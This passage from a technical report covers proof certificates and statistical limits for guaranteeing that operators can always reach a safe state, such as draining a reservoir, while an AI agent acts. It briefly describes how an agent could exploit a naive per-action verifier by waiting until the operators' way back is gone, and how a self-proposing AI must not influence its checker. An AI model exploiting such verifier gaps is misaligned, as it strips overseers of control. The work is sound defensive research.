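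The proof uses a certificate, a finite description of a set or function over states. A program can check the certificate's conditions by looking one step ahead from each state or, if the model has too many states to list, by proving a formula about all of them.

### A set with no exit and a way back

Suppose a specification requires that the operators can always reach a goal $G$. The certificate consists of a set of states $I$, a return policy that the operators could follow to reach $G$, and a ranking function $U$ that gives each state in $I$ a whole number of at least 0. It is valid under these conditions:

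- The starting state is in $I$.
- No permitted action leads out of $I$. If $s$ is in $I$ and a permitted action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, then $s'$ is in $I$ too.
- Only states in $G$ have rank 0.
- From every other state in $I$, the return policy leads only to states in $I$ with a lower rank.

The system starts in $I$, and every step from a state in $I$ leads to another state in $I$, so by induction it never leaves. If the operators take over at any time, in some state $s$, the rank then falls by at least 1 at each step and cannot go below 0, so they reach $G$ within $U(s)$ steps. The largest rank in $I$ is therefore a sufficient valuation horizon.

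When the return route depends on chance, the conditions can be weaker. To show that the system never enters $L$, where the goal can no longer be reached, each state in $I$ outside $G$ only needs some action that may lead to a lower-ranked state in $I$. The backward search finds such ranks on a finite model by counting the arrows on a shortest route to $G$.

To be sure of eventually reaching the goal, the operators can use a non-negative function $W$ that falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each step of the return policy. They then reach the goal in at most $W(s)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops at a distance of 1. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards with probability $3/4$ and 0.01 backwards otherwise. The distance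 falls by an average of 0.005 per step, so the robot needs an average of 1,800 steps to cover the 9 units.

### Maintenance before a deadline

In version A of the reservoir, the treated valve is certain to seize after $D$ steps. Suppose a crew can service the valve, which restores the full $D$ steps. Draining a full reservoir takes ten steps, and the crew cannot work on the valve during that time. Let $n$ be the number of steps left before the valve seizes and $w$ the number of steps of draining still needed. The agent may order a service at any time, but it may wait only while $n>w$.

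For the certificate, let $I$ contain every state with $n\ge w$. The return policy is to open the valve and leave it open, and the rank is $w$. If $D$ is at least 10, the starting state, which has $n=D$ and $w=10$, is in $I$. The table shows the check for each move.

| Move | New state | Why the state stays in $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, if $n>w$ | $(n-1,\;w)$ | $n>w$ gives $n-1\ge w$ |
| Service | $(D,\;w)$ | $D\ge 10\ge w$ |
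| Drain for one step | $(n-1,\;w-1)$ | Both numbers fall by 1 |

Draining also lowers the rank by 1, and rank 0 means the reservoir is empty. The operators can therefore drain the reservoir at any time, however long the agent runs. If $D=1{,}000$, the agent can put off each service for 990 steps. The same table works if $D$ is a billion, although a list of the states would then have about 11 billion entries.

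The deadline in the rule must leave time for the ten steps of draining. If the agent could wait until the last step before the valve seized, it could reach a state with $n=5$ and $w=10$. The valve would still work there, but the operators would no longer have time to empty the reservoir.

The table also assumes that every service succeeds. If a service can fail, ordering one when $n=w$ may lead out of $I$, so the engineer has to bound a probability.

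### A function that does not rise on average

A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of ever entering $L$. It is a function $V$ that gives every state a number of at least 0 and satisfies

$$V(s)\ge 1\ \text{ for } s\in L,\qquad \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\le V(s)\ \text{ for } s\notin L \text{ and every permitted } a.$$

The second inequality means that no permitted action raises the expected value of $V$. If both inequalities hold, a system starting in $s_0$ enters $L$ with probability at most $V(s_0)$.

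To prove this, let $T$ be the step at which the path first enters $L$, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. Let $X_t$ be the value of $V$ at step $t$, except that it keeps the value $V(s_T)$ from step $T$ onwards. Before step $T$ the expected value cannot rise, and afterwards $X_t$ does not change, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t]\le V(s_0)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

On the paths that have entered $L$ by step $t$, $X_t$ is at least 1. On the others it is at least 0. Therefore

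$$\Pr(T\le t)\le\mathbb{E}[X_t]\le V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. As $t$ grows, $\Pr(T\le t)$ rises to the probability that the path ever enters $L$, so that probability is also at most $V(s_0)$. This is a case of Ville's inequality. Because the condition covers every permitted action, the bound applies to any policy that uses only those actions, including policies that depend on the history.

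On a finite model, these conditions are the inequalities of the minimizing linear program, but a formula for $V$ can also cover infinitely many states. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) cites the result together with its converse. Under a fixed policy, some function always proves the best possible bound, because the probability of ever entering $L$, as a function of the starting state, satisfies the conditions.

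### Twenty spare valves

Suppose the operators keep a stock of spare valves with no upper limit. At each step, the stock rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. If it ever reaches zero, the operators permanently lose the option of draining the reservoir.

An engineer can look for a certificate of the form $V(n)=x^n$, where $n$ is now the number of spares. This equals 1 at $n=0$, as required. Its expected value stays constant if

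$$0.6\,x^{n+1}+0.4\,x^{n-1}=x^n,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 0.6x^2-x+0.4=0.$$

The solutions are $x=1$ and $x=2/3$, and the smaller one gives the better bound. From 20 spares, the probability of ever running out is at most

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^{20}\approx 0.0003.$$

This is also the exact probability, because if the stock never runs out, it grows without limit and $V$ tends to zero, so the starting value comes entirely from the cases where the stock runs out. Abate and Ichtchenko have a mirror image of this example, in which a gambler wins each round with probability 0.4 when their parameter $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A gambler who is 20 dollars in debt has the same 0.0003 chance of ever paying it off.

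If the stock is equally likely to rise or fall, the equation has only the solution $x=1$, and the bound is useless. No better certificate exists, because a walk with equal odds is certain to reach zero eventually. But a 100-step check gives a loss probability of 4.6% from 20 spares and zero from 101. To get within one percentage point of the true probability from 20 spares, the check would need about 2.5 million steps. The rule for choosing a discount factor from the expected time to loss gives no answer either, because that time is infinite, as Abate and Ichtchenko note.

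Small changes in the odds have large effects on the eventual risk.

| Chance that the stock rises | $x$ | Risk from 20 spares | Spares needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.0003 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 0.818 | 0.018 | 23 |
| 0.51 | 0.961 | 0.45 | 116 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

### Getting a horizon from a certificate

A certificate can also show how far a finite check has to look. Suppose $V$ shrinks on average by a factor $\alpha<1$ at each step before loss:

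$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\le\alpha V(s).$$

After $T$ steps, the paths that have not yet entered $L$ contribute at most $\alpha^TV(s_0)$ to the expected value of $V$. Applying the earlier bound from that step onwards gives

$$P_M(\infty)\le P_M(T)+\alpha^T V(s_0).$$

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this division in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* for systems that change continuously under random noise. They bounded the tail with an exponentially shrinking certificate, then applied a finite-time method to the remaining interval. On some examples, the combined bound was tighter than the one earlier methods derived from a single certificate for all time.

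For the spare valves, $V(n)=x^n$ shrinks by the factor $0.6x+0.4/x$. This factor is smallest at $x=\sqrt{2/3}$, which gives $\alpha\approx 0.98$ and $V(20)\approx 0.017$. The tail after 479 steps is below one in a million. The stock cannot grow beyond 499 in that time, so adding one millionth to the result of an ordinary check on 500 states bounds the risk for all time, even though the model has infinitely many states. With equal odds, the factor is never below 1, so this method gives no horizon.

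### Letting the function rise a little

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) reports that most existing work on verifying the safety of random systems uses certificates based on $c$-martingales, functions that can rise by a small amount $c$ at each step. These functions are easier to find, but the bound they give gets worse with time.

To derive it for a horizon of $H$ steps, add an allowance for the rises still to come:

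$$Y_k=V(s_k)+(H-k)\,c.$$

Each step can raise the expected value of $V$ by $c$ but lowers the allowance by the same amount, so $Y_k$ does not rise on average before loss. It starts at $V(s_0)+cH$, which gives

$$P_M(H)\le V(s_0)+cH.$$

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani proved this bound in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018). *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives the short proof that includes the allowance. With $V(s_0)=0.001$ and $c=10^{-6}$, the bound is 1.1% for 10,000 steps. At 999,000 steps, the bound reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

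Sometimes a better function removes the problem. In version B, suppose an engineer sets $V$ to 1 for a seized valve and 0 otherwise. At each step, a treated valve seizes with probability $p$, so $c=p$ and the bound is $pH$. If the engineer instead sets $V$ to the true probability of loss, $1/2$, for a valve that is still at risk, $V$ no longer rises, and the bound is $1/2$ for all time.

Another repair is to compare values several steps apart. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that a $c$-martingale can give a guarantee for unlimited time when combined with $k$-induction. Suppose that under a fixed policy $V$ may rise by $c$ at any one step but is never higher on average after $k$ steps. Taking every $k$-th step then splits the path into $k$ sequences, none of which rises on average. Their expected starting values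 are at most $V(s_0)$, $V(s_0)+c$ and so on up to $V(s_0)+(k-1)c$. Adding the $k$ bounds gives

$$P_M(\infty)\le k\,V(s_0)+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,c.$$

With the numbers above and $k=10$, this is about 1%, however long the system runs.

### Risks that never shrink

In other models, no function can certify a bound below 1 on the probability of eventual loss, because that probability is 1. This is the case whenever the chance of loss at the next step is at least $r>0$ from every state outside $L$. The option then survives $H$ steps with probability at most $(1-r)^H$, which tends to zero as $H$ grows. With $r=10^{-6}$ and a step of one hour, loss becomes more likely than not within about 79 years.

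Random noise can make a loss certain in the long run without a finite-horizon check revealing it. Jagtap and colleagues explained that a certificate for unlimited time assumes a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) gives only a finite-horizon guarantee when the noise has no maximum size. If the system stays in a bounded region and one large enough shock can destroy the option from anywhere in it, the chance of such a shock at each step may never fall below some fixed $r > 0$. The option is then certain to be lost eventually.

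A guarantee with no time limit requires the yearly risks to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Let $r_k$ be the probability of losing the option in year $k$ if it has survived until then. The probability of ever losing it is at most $r_1+r_2+r_3+\dots$, and loss is certain if this sum is infinite.

| Risk in year $k$ | Probability of loss within 100 years | Probability of loss at any time |
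|---|---|---|
| $0.01$ | 63% | 100% |
| $0.01/k$ | 5.1% | 100% |
| $0.01/k^2$ | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $0.01/2^k$ | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the risk of loss in year $k$ is $0.01/k$, loss is eventually certain, but it would take about $10^{30}$ years to become more likely than not. An engineer with a record of only the first century would have little reason to expect it.

The risk may also be constant per incident instead of per year. In the lending casino of Abate and Ichtchenko, a gambler tosses a fair coin while solvent, but the coin is biased against a gambler in debt. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a gambler who falls one dollar into debt recovers with probability $2/3$ and otherwise stays in debt forever. A solvent gambler always falls into debt again eventually, so permanent debt is certain. But the average wait from solvency to debt is infinite, so long solvent periods can make the danger look remote.

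### Checking again before every action

An engineer who has no certificate for everything an agent might do over its lifetime can instead check each action just before the agent takes it, to ensure that a proved way back always remains. The way back should lead to a closed set of states where the operators, or a simple controller, can hold the system indefinitely with the option open. Otherwise the only way to avoid losing the option might be to use it at once.

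The procedure starts with a proved route from the present state into that set. When the agent proposes an action, the verifier looks for a proved route of at most $h$ steps from every state the action could lead to. If it finds one for each, the action goes ahead, and the new route replaces the old one. If it runs out of time, the agent has to take the next step of the old route. In both cases, the system has a proved route at the next step, so by induction it always has one, even though the verifier never checks routes longer than $h$ steps. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

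A repeated search for losses gives no such guarantee. Suppose a crew takes 24 steps to reach the treated valve in version A, and the verifier approves waiting if the valve will not seize within the next 20 steps. The agent can then wait until 20 steps are left, when it is too late to call the crew. A verifier that requires a way back approves waiting only if the crew would still arrive in time when called at the next step.

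If the routes are only likely to succeed, the risks accumulate. Suppose the verifier approves any action that leaves at most a 1% chance of ever losing the option. An agent could take a 1% risk of immediate loss at every step and face no other risk. Each action would pass the check, but after 100 steps there would be a 63% chance that the operators had lost the option.

The verifier can prevent this by making the 1% a limit on total risk over the system's whole life. For example, it can allow a risk of 0.5% for the first risky action, 0.25% for the second, and half as much for each one after that. If it has a supermartingale certificate, it can instead approve only actions that do not raise the expected value of $V$. If a lucky outcome lowers $V$, the agent cannot then take an action expected to raise it back to 1%.

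### Sets of probability distributions

The specification $\Delta_t\le\delta$ limits a difference between expected values at each moment, and a certificate for it has to describe the probabilities of all the states at once. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) uses sets of probability distributions for this. Such a set is an inductive invariant if it contains the starting distribution and every step from a distribution in the set leads to another distribution in the set. If every distribution in the set also meets the specification, the system meets it forever.

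Their example has three states. The system moves from A to B and from B to C. From C, it moves to A or stays in C with equal probability. It starts in each state with probability $1/3$, and the probability of being in C must never fall below $1/4$. If an option is available only in C and the baseline always keeps it available, this requirement is equivalent to $\Delta_t\le 3/4$.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the present probabilities of the three states. One step later they are

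$$a'=\tfrac12c,\qquad b'=a,\qquad c'=b+\tfrac12c.$$

The requirement $c\ge 1/4$ does not preserve itself. With $a=3/4$, $b=0$ and $c=1/4$, the next value of $c$ is $1/8$. Akshay and colleagues therefore added the condition $a\le c$. It holds at the start, and because the three probabilities add up to 1,

$$c'-a'=b\ge 0,\qquad c'-\tfrac14=\tfrac14(c-a)+\tfrac34b\ge 0.$$

So both conditions hold again after each step. An invariant made of linear inequalities like these is called affine.

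To find such a set automatically, their program fixes the number of inequalities and leaves the coefficients unknown. It then uses Farkas' lemma, by which one linear inequality follows from others exactly when it is a combination of them with non-negative multipliers, plus a non-negative constant. In the example, the multipliers $1/4$ and $3/4$ prove that $c'$ is at least $1/4$. The program passes the resulting equations to a solver, which searches for the coefficients, the multipliers and a suitable policy at the same time. This method finds a proof if the policy needs no memory and some affine invariant of the chosen size proves the specification. The program's own memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

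Every safe system has an inductive invariant, since the set of all distributions it reaches is one. But that set may have no finite description that a program can check, so its existence does not solve the Positivity problem. Searching only for affine invariants avoids the problem but leaves some safe systems unproven.

Another invariant works in every Markov chain. If two courses follow the same policy from now on, the total variation distance between their distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) never grows. For an option whose value lies between 0 and 1, $\Delta_t$ is at most this distance. So if an action changes the next state with probability at most 0.01 and the two courses follow the same policy afterwards, $\Delta_t$ never exceeds 0.01. This bound does not help with the treated valve, because the treatment changes the state with certainty.

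### Finding certificates

Most search methods resemble the one for affine invariants. An engineer chooses a family of functions, such as polynomials up to a certain degree, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Feng and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to find polynomial certificates.

More recent work represents the function with a neural network. A learning program adjusts the network until the conditions seem to hold, and a separate program looks for states where they fail. Giacobbe and colleagues cite such work from 2021 to 2025.

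Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, showed that reinforcement learning could supply certificates as a by-product. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in a goal that it never leaves once it arrives, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its discounted value under policy $\pi$. Before the goal there is no reward, so

$$V^\pi(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')],\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]=\frac{V^\pi(s)}{\gamma}.$$

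The value rises on average at every step, so subtracting it from its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives a non-negative function that falls on average as the agent approaches the goal. If the expected time to the goal has an upper limit, the average fall is always at least some fixed amount, which proves that the agent is certain to reach the goal. This conclusion involves no discounting, even though the function comes from a discounted calculation. The paper extends the idea to a wide class of specifications and to models with infinitely many states.

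Discounting still affects how accurate the function has to be. If the goal is exactly 1,000 steps away and $\gamma=0.99$, the average fall per step is $\gamma^{999}$, or about 0.00004, while the values range up to 100. A small error in a learned value function could easily turn that fall into a rise. Abate and colleagues have not yet tested learned functions. They solved for the value functions directly in a small gridworld with random movements, checked the certificate conditions and confirmed the results with PRISM.

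### Checking certificates independently

The program that finds a certificate does not have to be reliable, because a much simpler program can check the certificate. On a finite model, the checker evaluates one inequality for each state and action, which takes about as long as one sweep of value iteration. An AI system could propose certificates for its own actions, as long as it cannot influence the checker or the model.

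The checker has to be careful with rounding. For the spare valves, the exact base is $2/3$. If an engineer rounds it up to 0.6667, then

$$0.6\times0.6667^2+0.4\approx0.66669\le0.6667,$$

so the certificate is valid, and the bound from 20 spares is still 0.0003. If the engineer rounds down to 0.6666, the left-hand side is about 0.66661, which is slightly too large. The checker has to reject the certificate even though the error is tiny. Exact fractions, or arithmetic that always rounds in the cautious direction, make this kind of check trustworthy.

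For a neural network, the inequality must hold at every state, not just at sampled ones. One way to prove this is to divide the states into small cells and bound how much the function can change within each. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the check can take longer than the training.

A certificate that is valid for the world model may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that watches a running system for evidence that its certificate no longer holds. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs.

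### When the search finds nothing

A search for a certificate can fail even when the option is in little danger. Suppose an engineer looks for a polynomial certificate for the spare valves. Any nonconstant polynomial that is never negative must eventually increase with the stock. Because the stock tends to rise, the polynomial then rises on average too, which violates the conditions. Only constants remain, and a constant of at least 1 gives a useless bound. So the engineer could try polynomials of every degree without success, although the true risk is 0.0003 and the formula $(2/3)^n$ proves it.

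A search can also fail because it restricts the policy. In the three-state example, the agent can choose to stay in A instead of moving to B. Akshay and colleagues showed that if the agent starts in A with probability $3/4$ and in B with probability $1/4$, it can keep the probability of B at exactly $1/4$ forever, but only by choosing at random with different odds at every step. A search limited to policies without memory would miss this solution.

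When one certificate fails, another may still work. Suppose part of the robot's route is a slope that raises the chance of slipping from 0.25 to as much as 0.35. At the steepest point, the distance falls by only 0.003 per step on average, so a certificate that requires a fall of 0.005 fails. The robot is still certain to arrive, and a certificate that requires a fall of 0.003 proves it.

To conclude that an option is in danger, the engineer needs a certificate of loss. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives conditions for both lower and upper bounds on the probability that a system under a neural-network controller stays safe forever. Subtracting the upper bound from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability of loss. For the spare valves with equal odds, a proof rule that Abate and Ichtchenko use shows that loss is certain. The function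 $W(n)=n$ never rises on average, and from every positive stock it has at least a one-half chance of falling by 1. Under the rule, these two facts prove that the stock eventually reaches zero.

Abate and Ichtchenko, whose work was partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, also gave the first such rules that are complete for a broad class of specifications on models with countably many states. The class includes requirements that an option keep returning after every outage. If the requirement holds with certainty, a certificate exists. If it holds with some lower probability, certificates exist for bounds arbitrarily close to that probability. But for models that can run arbitrary programs, no search can find a certificate in every case where one exists. If the search finds neither a certificate of safety nor one of loss, the verifier should report the result as unknown, and the agent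 should not take the action.

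## When the model is learned or only approximately right

A valid certificate bounds the probability of loss in the world model for all time. But the real system may differ from the model, and engineers often have to estimate transition probabilities from limited observations. If a small error can recur at every step, the guarantee for the real system weakens over time.

### How errors accumulate

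Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and permitted actions, between the real and modelled probabilities of the next state. Suppose we run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, coordinating their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they move to the same state with probability at least $1-e$, so they stay together for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. The model can be wrong about a loss only if the two have separated. Therefore

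$$\bigl|P_{\text{real}}(H)-P_M(H)\bigr|\le 1-(1-e)^H\le eH.$$

With $e=10^{-6}$, the error is at most 1% over 10,000 steps. After a million steps, $eH$ equals 1, so the simpler bound rules nothing out. The sharper bound allows an error of up to 63% at that point and up to 95% after three million steps.

The simpler bound appears as a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026). Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the sharper one in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and used it to bound errors in discounted value. To prove that their value bound cannot be improved, they compared a model that never leaves either of its two states with one that moves from the first state to the second with probability $e$ at each step. Similarly, if an untreated valve works forever in the model but really has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing at each step, the model's probability of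 eventual loss is 0 and the true probability is 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues gave a similar formula for a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. A policy proved to meet an $n$-step specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a million steps and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this lower bound is about 37%.

These are worst cases, and errors don't always accumulate. In version B of the reservoir, a treated valve eventually seizes with probability $s/(s+r)$, where $s$ and $r$ are the chances per step of seizure and replacement. If both estimates are within 1% of the true values, the estimated probability is between 0.495 and 0.505, however long the valve lasts. But an absolute error of one in a million could mean that replacement never happens, which makes seizure certain.

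### A million steps without a loss

Suppose an engineer has no model of how the valve fails and only observes that it has worked for $N$ steps. If every step carries the same independent risk $r$, a record this good has probability $(1-r)^N$. The engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk that makes this probability less than 5%. That leaves

$$r\le 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N},$$

or about 3 in a million after a million steps. At that level of risk, the probability of surviving the next million steps is again $(1-r)^N=5\%$. The record is therefore consistent with a 95% chance of loss over the next million steps.

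The same holds for every $N$. To lower the upper limit on the risk over the next million steps to 1%, the engineer would need about 298 million steps without a loss. No finite record of this kind gives a limit below 100% for the unbounded future.

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a vehicle that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, so the record supports the conclusion with only 63% confidence. They also warned that the inference fails if conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous vehicles. They expected such changes to be a particular problem for long-term guarantees, because powerful AI systems are themselves likely to create new situations.

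The assumption of equal risk at every step also excludes delayed effects. In version A, an engineer could watch a thousand treated valves for 1,000 steps each and collect a million steps without a loss, even if every valve were going to seize at step 1,001.

### Objectives that no finite sample can settle

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem, often with objectives stated in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL describes infinite paths with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "the valve always works" or "the reservoir is eventually empty". The learner samples transitions from an unknown MDP and then must choose a policy that satisfies the formula with nearly the highest possible probability.

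An objective is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from samples in every MDP, with any required accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL objective is learnable with a number of samples polynomial in these quantities if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed horizon $H$ such that any two paths with the same first $H$ steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. For example, "the valve works for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "the valve always works" is not, because the valve can first fail after any fixed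 horizon.

Their proof uses a pair of MDPs, which we can describe with two kinds of grease for a worn valve. In one MDP, each application of red grease has a small probability $p$ of fixing the valve permanently, and each application of blue grease has the same probability of seizing it permanently. Otherwise, the valve stays worn. In the other MDP, the effects of the two greases are swapped. The objective is to fix the valve eventually, which a policy can achieve with probability 1 by always using the grease that fixes it.

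Until the learner has seen a valve become fixed or seized, the two worlds look identical. Any policy's success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so if $\varepsilon<1/2$, no policy is close to optimal in both. A learner without this evidence therefore has at most a 50% chance of choosing a good policy in at least one of the worlds. The probability that $N$ samples contain no such evidence is at least $(1-p)^N$, so a failure probability of at most $\delta$ requires

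$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the learner needs at least 2.3 million samples. As $p$ approaches zero, the requirement grows without limit, and the learner doesn't know $p$.

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, they found a loop that a path can follow for any number of rounds without settling whether it satisfies the formula. For example, staying in the loop forever may satisfy the formula, while leaving it at any time leads to a violation. Replacing the worn valve with this loop and making the exits rare gives a pair of MDPs with the same lower bound.

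The theorem is about choosing a policy, but the same idea limits a verifier that tests one fixed policy by sampling. Suppose the verifier makes a million observations of a valve that never seizes and approves it with probability 95%. If a second valve seizes with probability $10^{-8}$ at each step, its observations will match the first valve's at least 99% of the time. The verifier will therefore approve the second valve with probability at least 94%, although that valve is certain to seize eventually.

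Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. On a simple pair like the one above, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They counted a policy as successful if it came within 0.1 of the best possible probability. For each $p$, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller $p$ required more samples. A gridworld with traps gave similar results.

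They described the number of samples as growing exponentially, but they reduced $p$ by a constant factor each time, so growth in proportion to $1/p$ would also look exponential from one setting to the next. The lower bound for 90% reliability rises from 16 samples at $p=0.1$ to about 1,600 at $p=0.001$. The experiments confirm that existing algorithms depend on $p$, but the claim that no algorithm can avoid this dependence relies on the proof.

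### Why discounting makes learning possible

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition that guarantees learnability. For every accuracy $\varepsilon$, there must be a horizon $H$ such that any two paths with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$. Discounted rewards meet this condition because the steps after $H$ have little weight. The objective "never lose the option" does not meet it, because two paths can agree for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

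In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues applied discounting to temporal logic. In their version, "always $p$" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails. They proved that objectives in this logic are PAC-learnable without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

The learner gives up the ability to distinguish late failure from no failure. With $\lambda=0.99$, a valve that seizes at step 1,000 scores 0.99996. A valve with a one-in-a-million chance of seizing at each step has an expected score of about 0.9999, although it is certain to seize eventually. An algorithm that guarantees a score within 0.001 of the best possible may therefore return a policy that is certain to lose the option.

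Model error also has a limited effect on discounted values. If the rewards are correct, the bound of Lobel and Parr, as a fraction of the highest possible value, is

$$\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma+\gamma e}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=10^{-6}$, this is about 0.0001. The same model could be completely wrong about whether the option is eventually lost.

Discounted logic also has a drawback when the MDP is known. For ordinary LTL, algorithms can compute an optimal policy that needs only finite memory. Alur and colleagues showed that an optimal policy may need infinite memory when a formula uses several different discount factors, and they listed computing an optimal policy in that case as an open problem. When the formula uses a single discount factor, finite memory is enough and an algorithm can compute the policy.

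A fixed cut-off makes learning possible too, but it can make different specifications equivalent. Alur and colleagues pointed out that on finite paths, "$p$ keeps recurring" and "$p$ eventually holds forever" both mean that $p$ holds at the last step. A verifier using such a cut-off could not distinguish a valve that keeps needing repairs from one that is permanently fixed.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

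Yang and colleagues noted that algorithms can give guarantees for undiscounted objectives if they have more information about the environment, such as a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every non-zero transition probability. With this bound, a possible transition has probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$ of never appearing in $N$ observations of its state and action. If $p_{\min}=0.001$, about 3,000 observations are enough to rule out one transition with 95% confidence if it never appears. To rule out up to 1,000 transitions with 95% confidence in all of them together, the engineer needs about 9,900 observations of each relevant state and action.

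This turns a statistical record into a list of possible transitions, which the graph searches can use without a time limit. But the lower bound has to come from a source other than the record. It may be reasonable for software that picks uniformly from 1,000 outcomes, but a physical valve can have failure modes with any probability. Other methods assume that the time the MDP takes to settle into a steady state is known. Yang and colleagues also cited an algorithm that returns a policy and an error bound within a set time, though the bound may be 1, which excludes nothing.

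If engineers know the transition graph from the design, they need data only for the probabilities. Suppose there are $m$ undecided states under a fixed policy and every non-zero probability is within a fraction $\delta<1$ of its true value. The probability of eventual loss can be written as a ratio of two sums, in which every term is a product of $m$ transition probabilities, one for each undecided state. The error therefore changes it by a factor of at most

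$$\left(\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^m.$$

For 30 undecided states, this factor is about 1.8 if $\delta=1\%$ and 1.06 if $\delta=0.1\%$, and it does not depend on time. However, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 38 billion observations.

### Errors that void a structural proof

A structural proof uses only the graph of possible transitions, so errors in the probabilities don't affect it as long as the graph is correct. But omitting a single possible transition can invalidate it. If the model leaves out a one-in-a-billion chance at each step that the valve seizes, the proof that the valve works forever is wrong, and the valve is certain to seize eventually.

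Dalrymple and colleagues recommended that a world model over-approximate the possible effects where feasible, which means including transitions that might not occur. Including them is cautious when the verifier searches for ways to cause harm, but not when it searches for a way back, because the backward search assumes that someone can use every transition in the model. If the model contains a crew that can free a seized valve but no such crew exists, the verifier will class a lost option as open.

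The verifier should therefore use one list of every transition that may happen to work out what the system can cause, and a second list of only the transitions the operators can rely on to work out whether they can still reach the goal. The next table shows how different errors affect a proof that the option always stays open.

| Error in the model | Is the proof still valid? |
|---|---|
| Gives a possible transition the wrong non-zero probability | Yes |
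| Includes a harmful transition that cannot happen | Yes |
| Omits a way back that exists | Yes |
| Omits a harmful transition | No |
| Includes a way back that does not exist | No |
| Omits a fact that affects which transitions are possible | No, unless the lists cover every case |

A proof that is void because its model omits some transitions can still support a claim about a limited time. If the omitted transitions together have a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per step, the chance that any of them occurs in 50 years of hourly steps is at most about 0.04%. Engineers can also require a supermartingale certificate's inequality to hold for a whole range of transition probabilities. The resulting bound has no time limit as long as the true probabilities stay in that range.

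### Worst-case transition sets

An engineer who knows only roughly how likely each transition is can replace the single estimate with a set of distributions and compute the highest risk over the whole set. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* uses sets of this kind. For a state and action with $k\ge 2$ possible successors and $n$ observations, the set contains every distribution on those successors whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

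$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of such state–action pairs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every set contains its true distribution. In the worst case, up to $\beta/2$ of the probability moves from the safest successors to the most dangerous ones. The program recalculates this worst case at every step of value iteration.

The sets can be very conservative about rare events. With two possible successors, a million observations, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta/2$ is about 0.0014. If the valve never seized in those observations, this is the worst-case risk of seizure per step, which compounds to 2% over 16 steps and 74% over 1,000 steps. The bound for a loss-free record is about 450 times smaller per step, since it shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. Under either bound, no finite amount of data can rule out seizure while it remains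 a possible successor.

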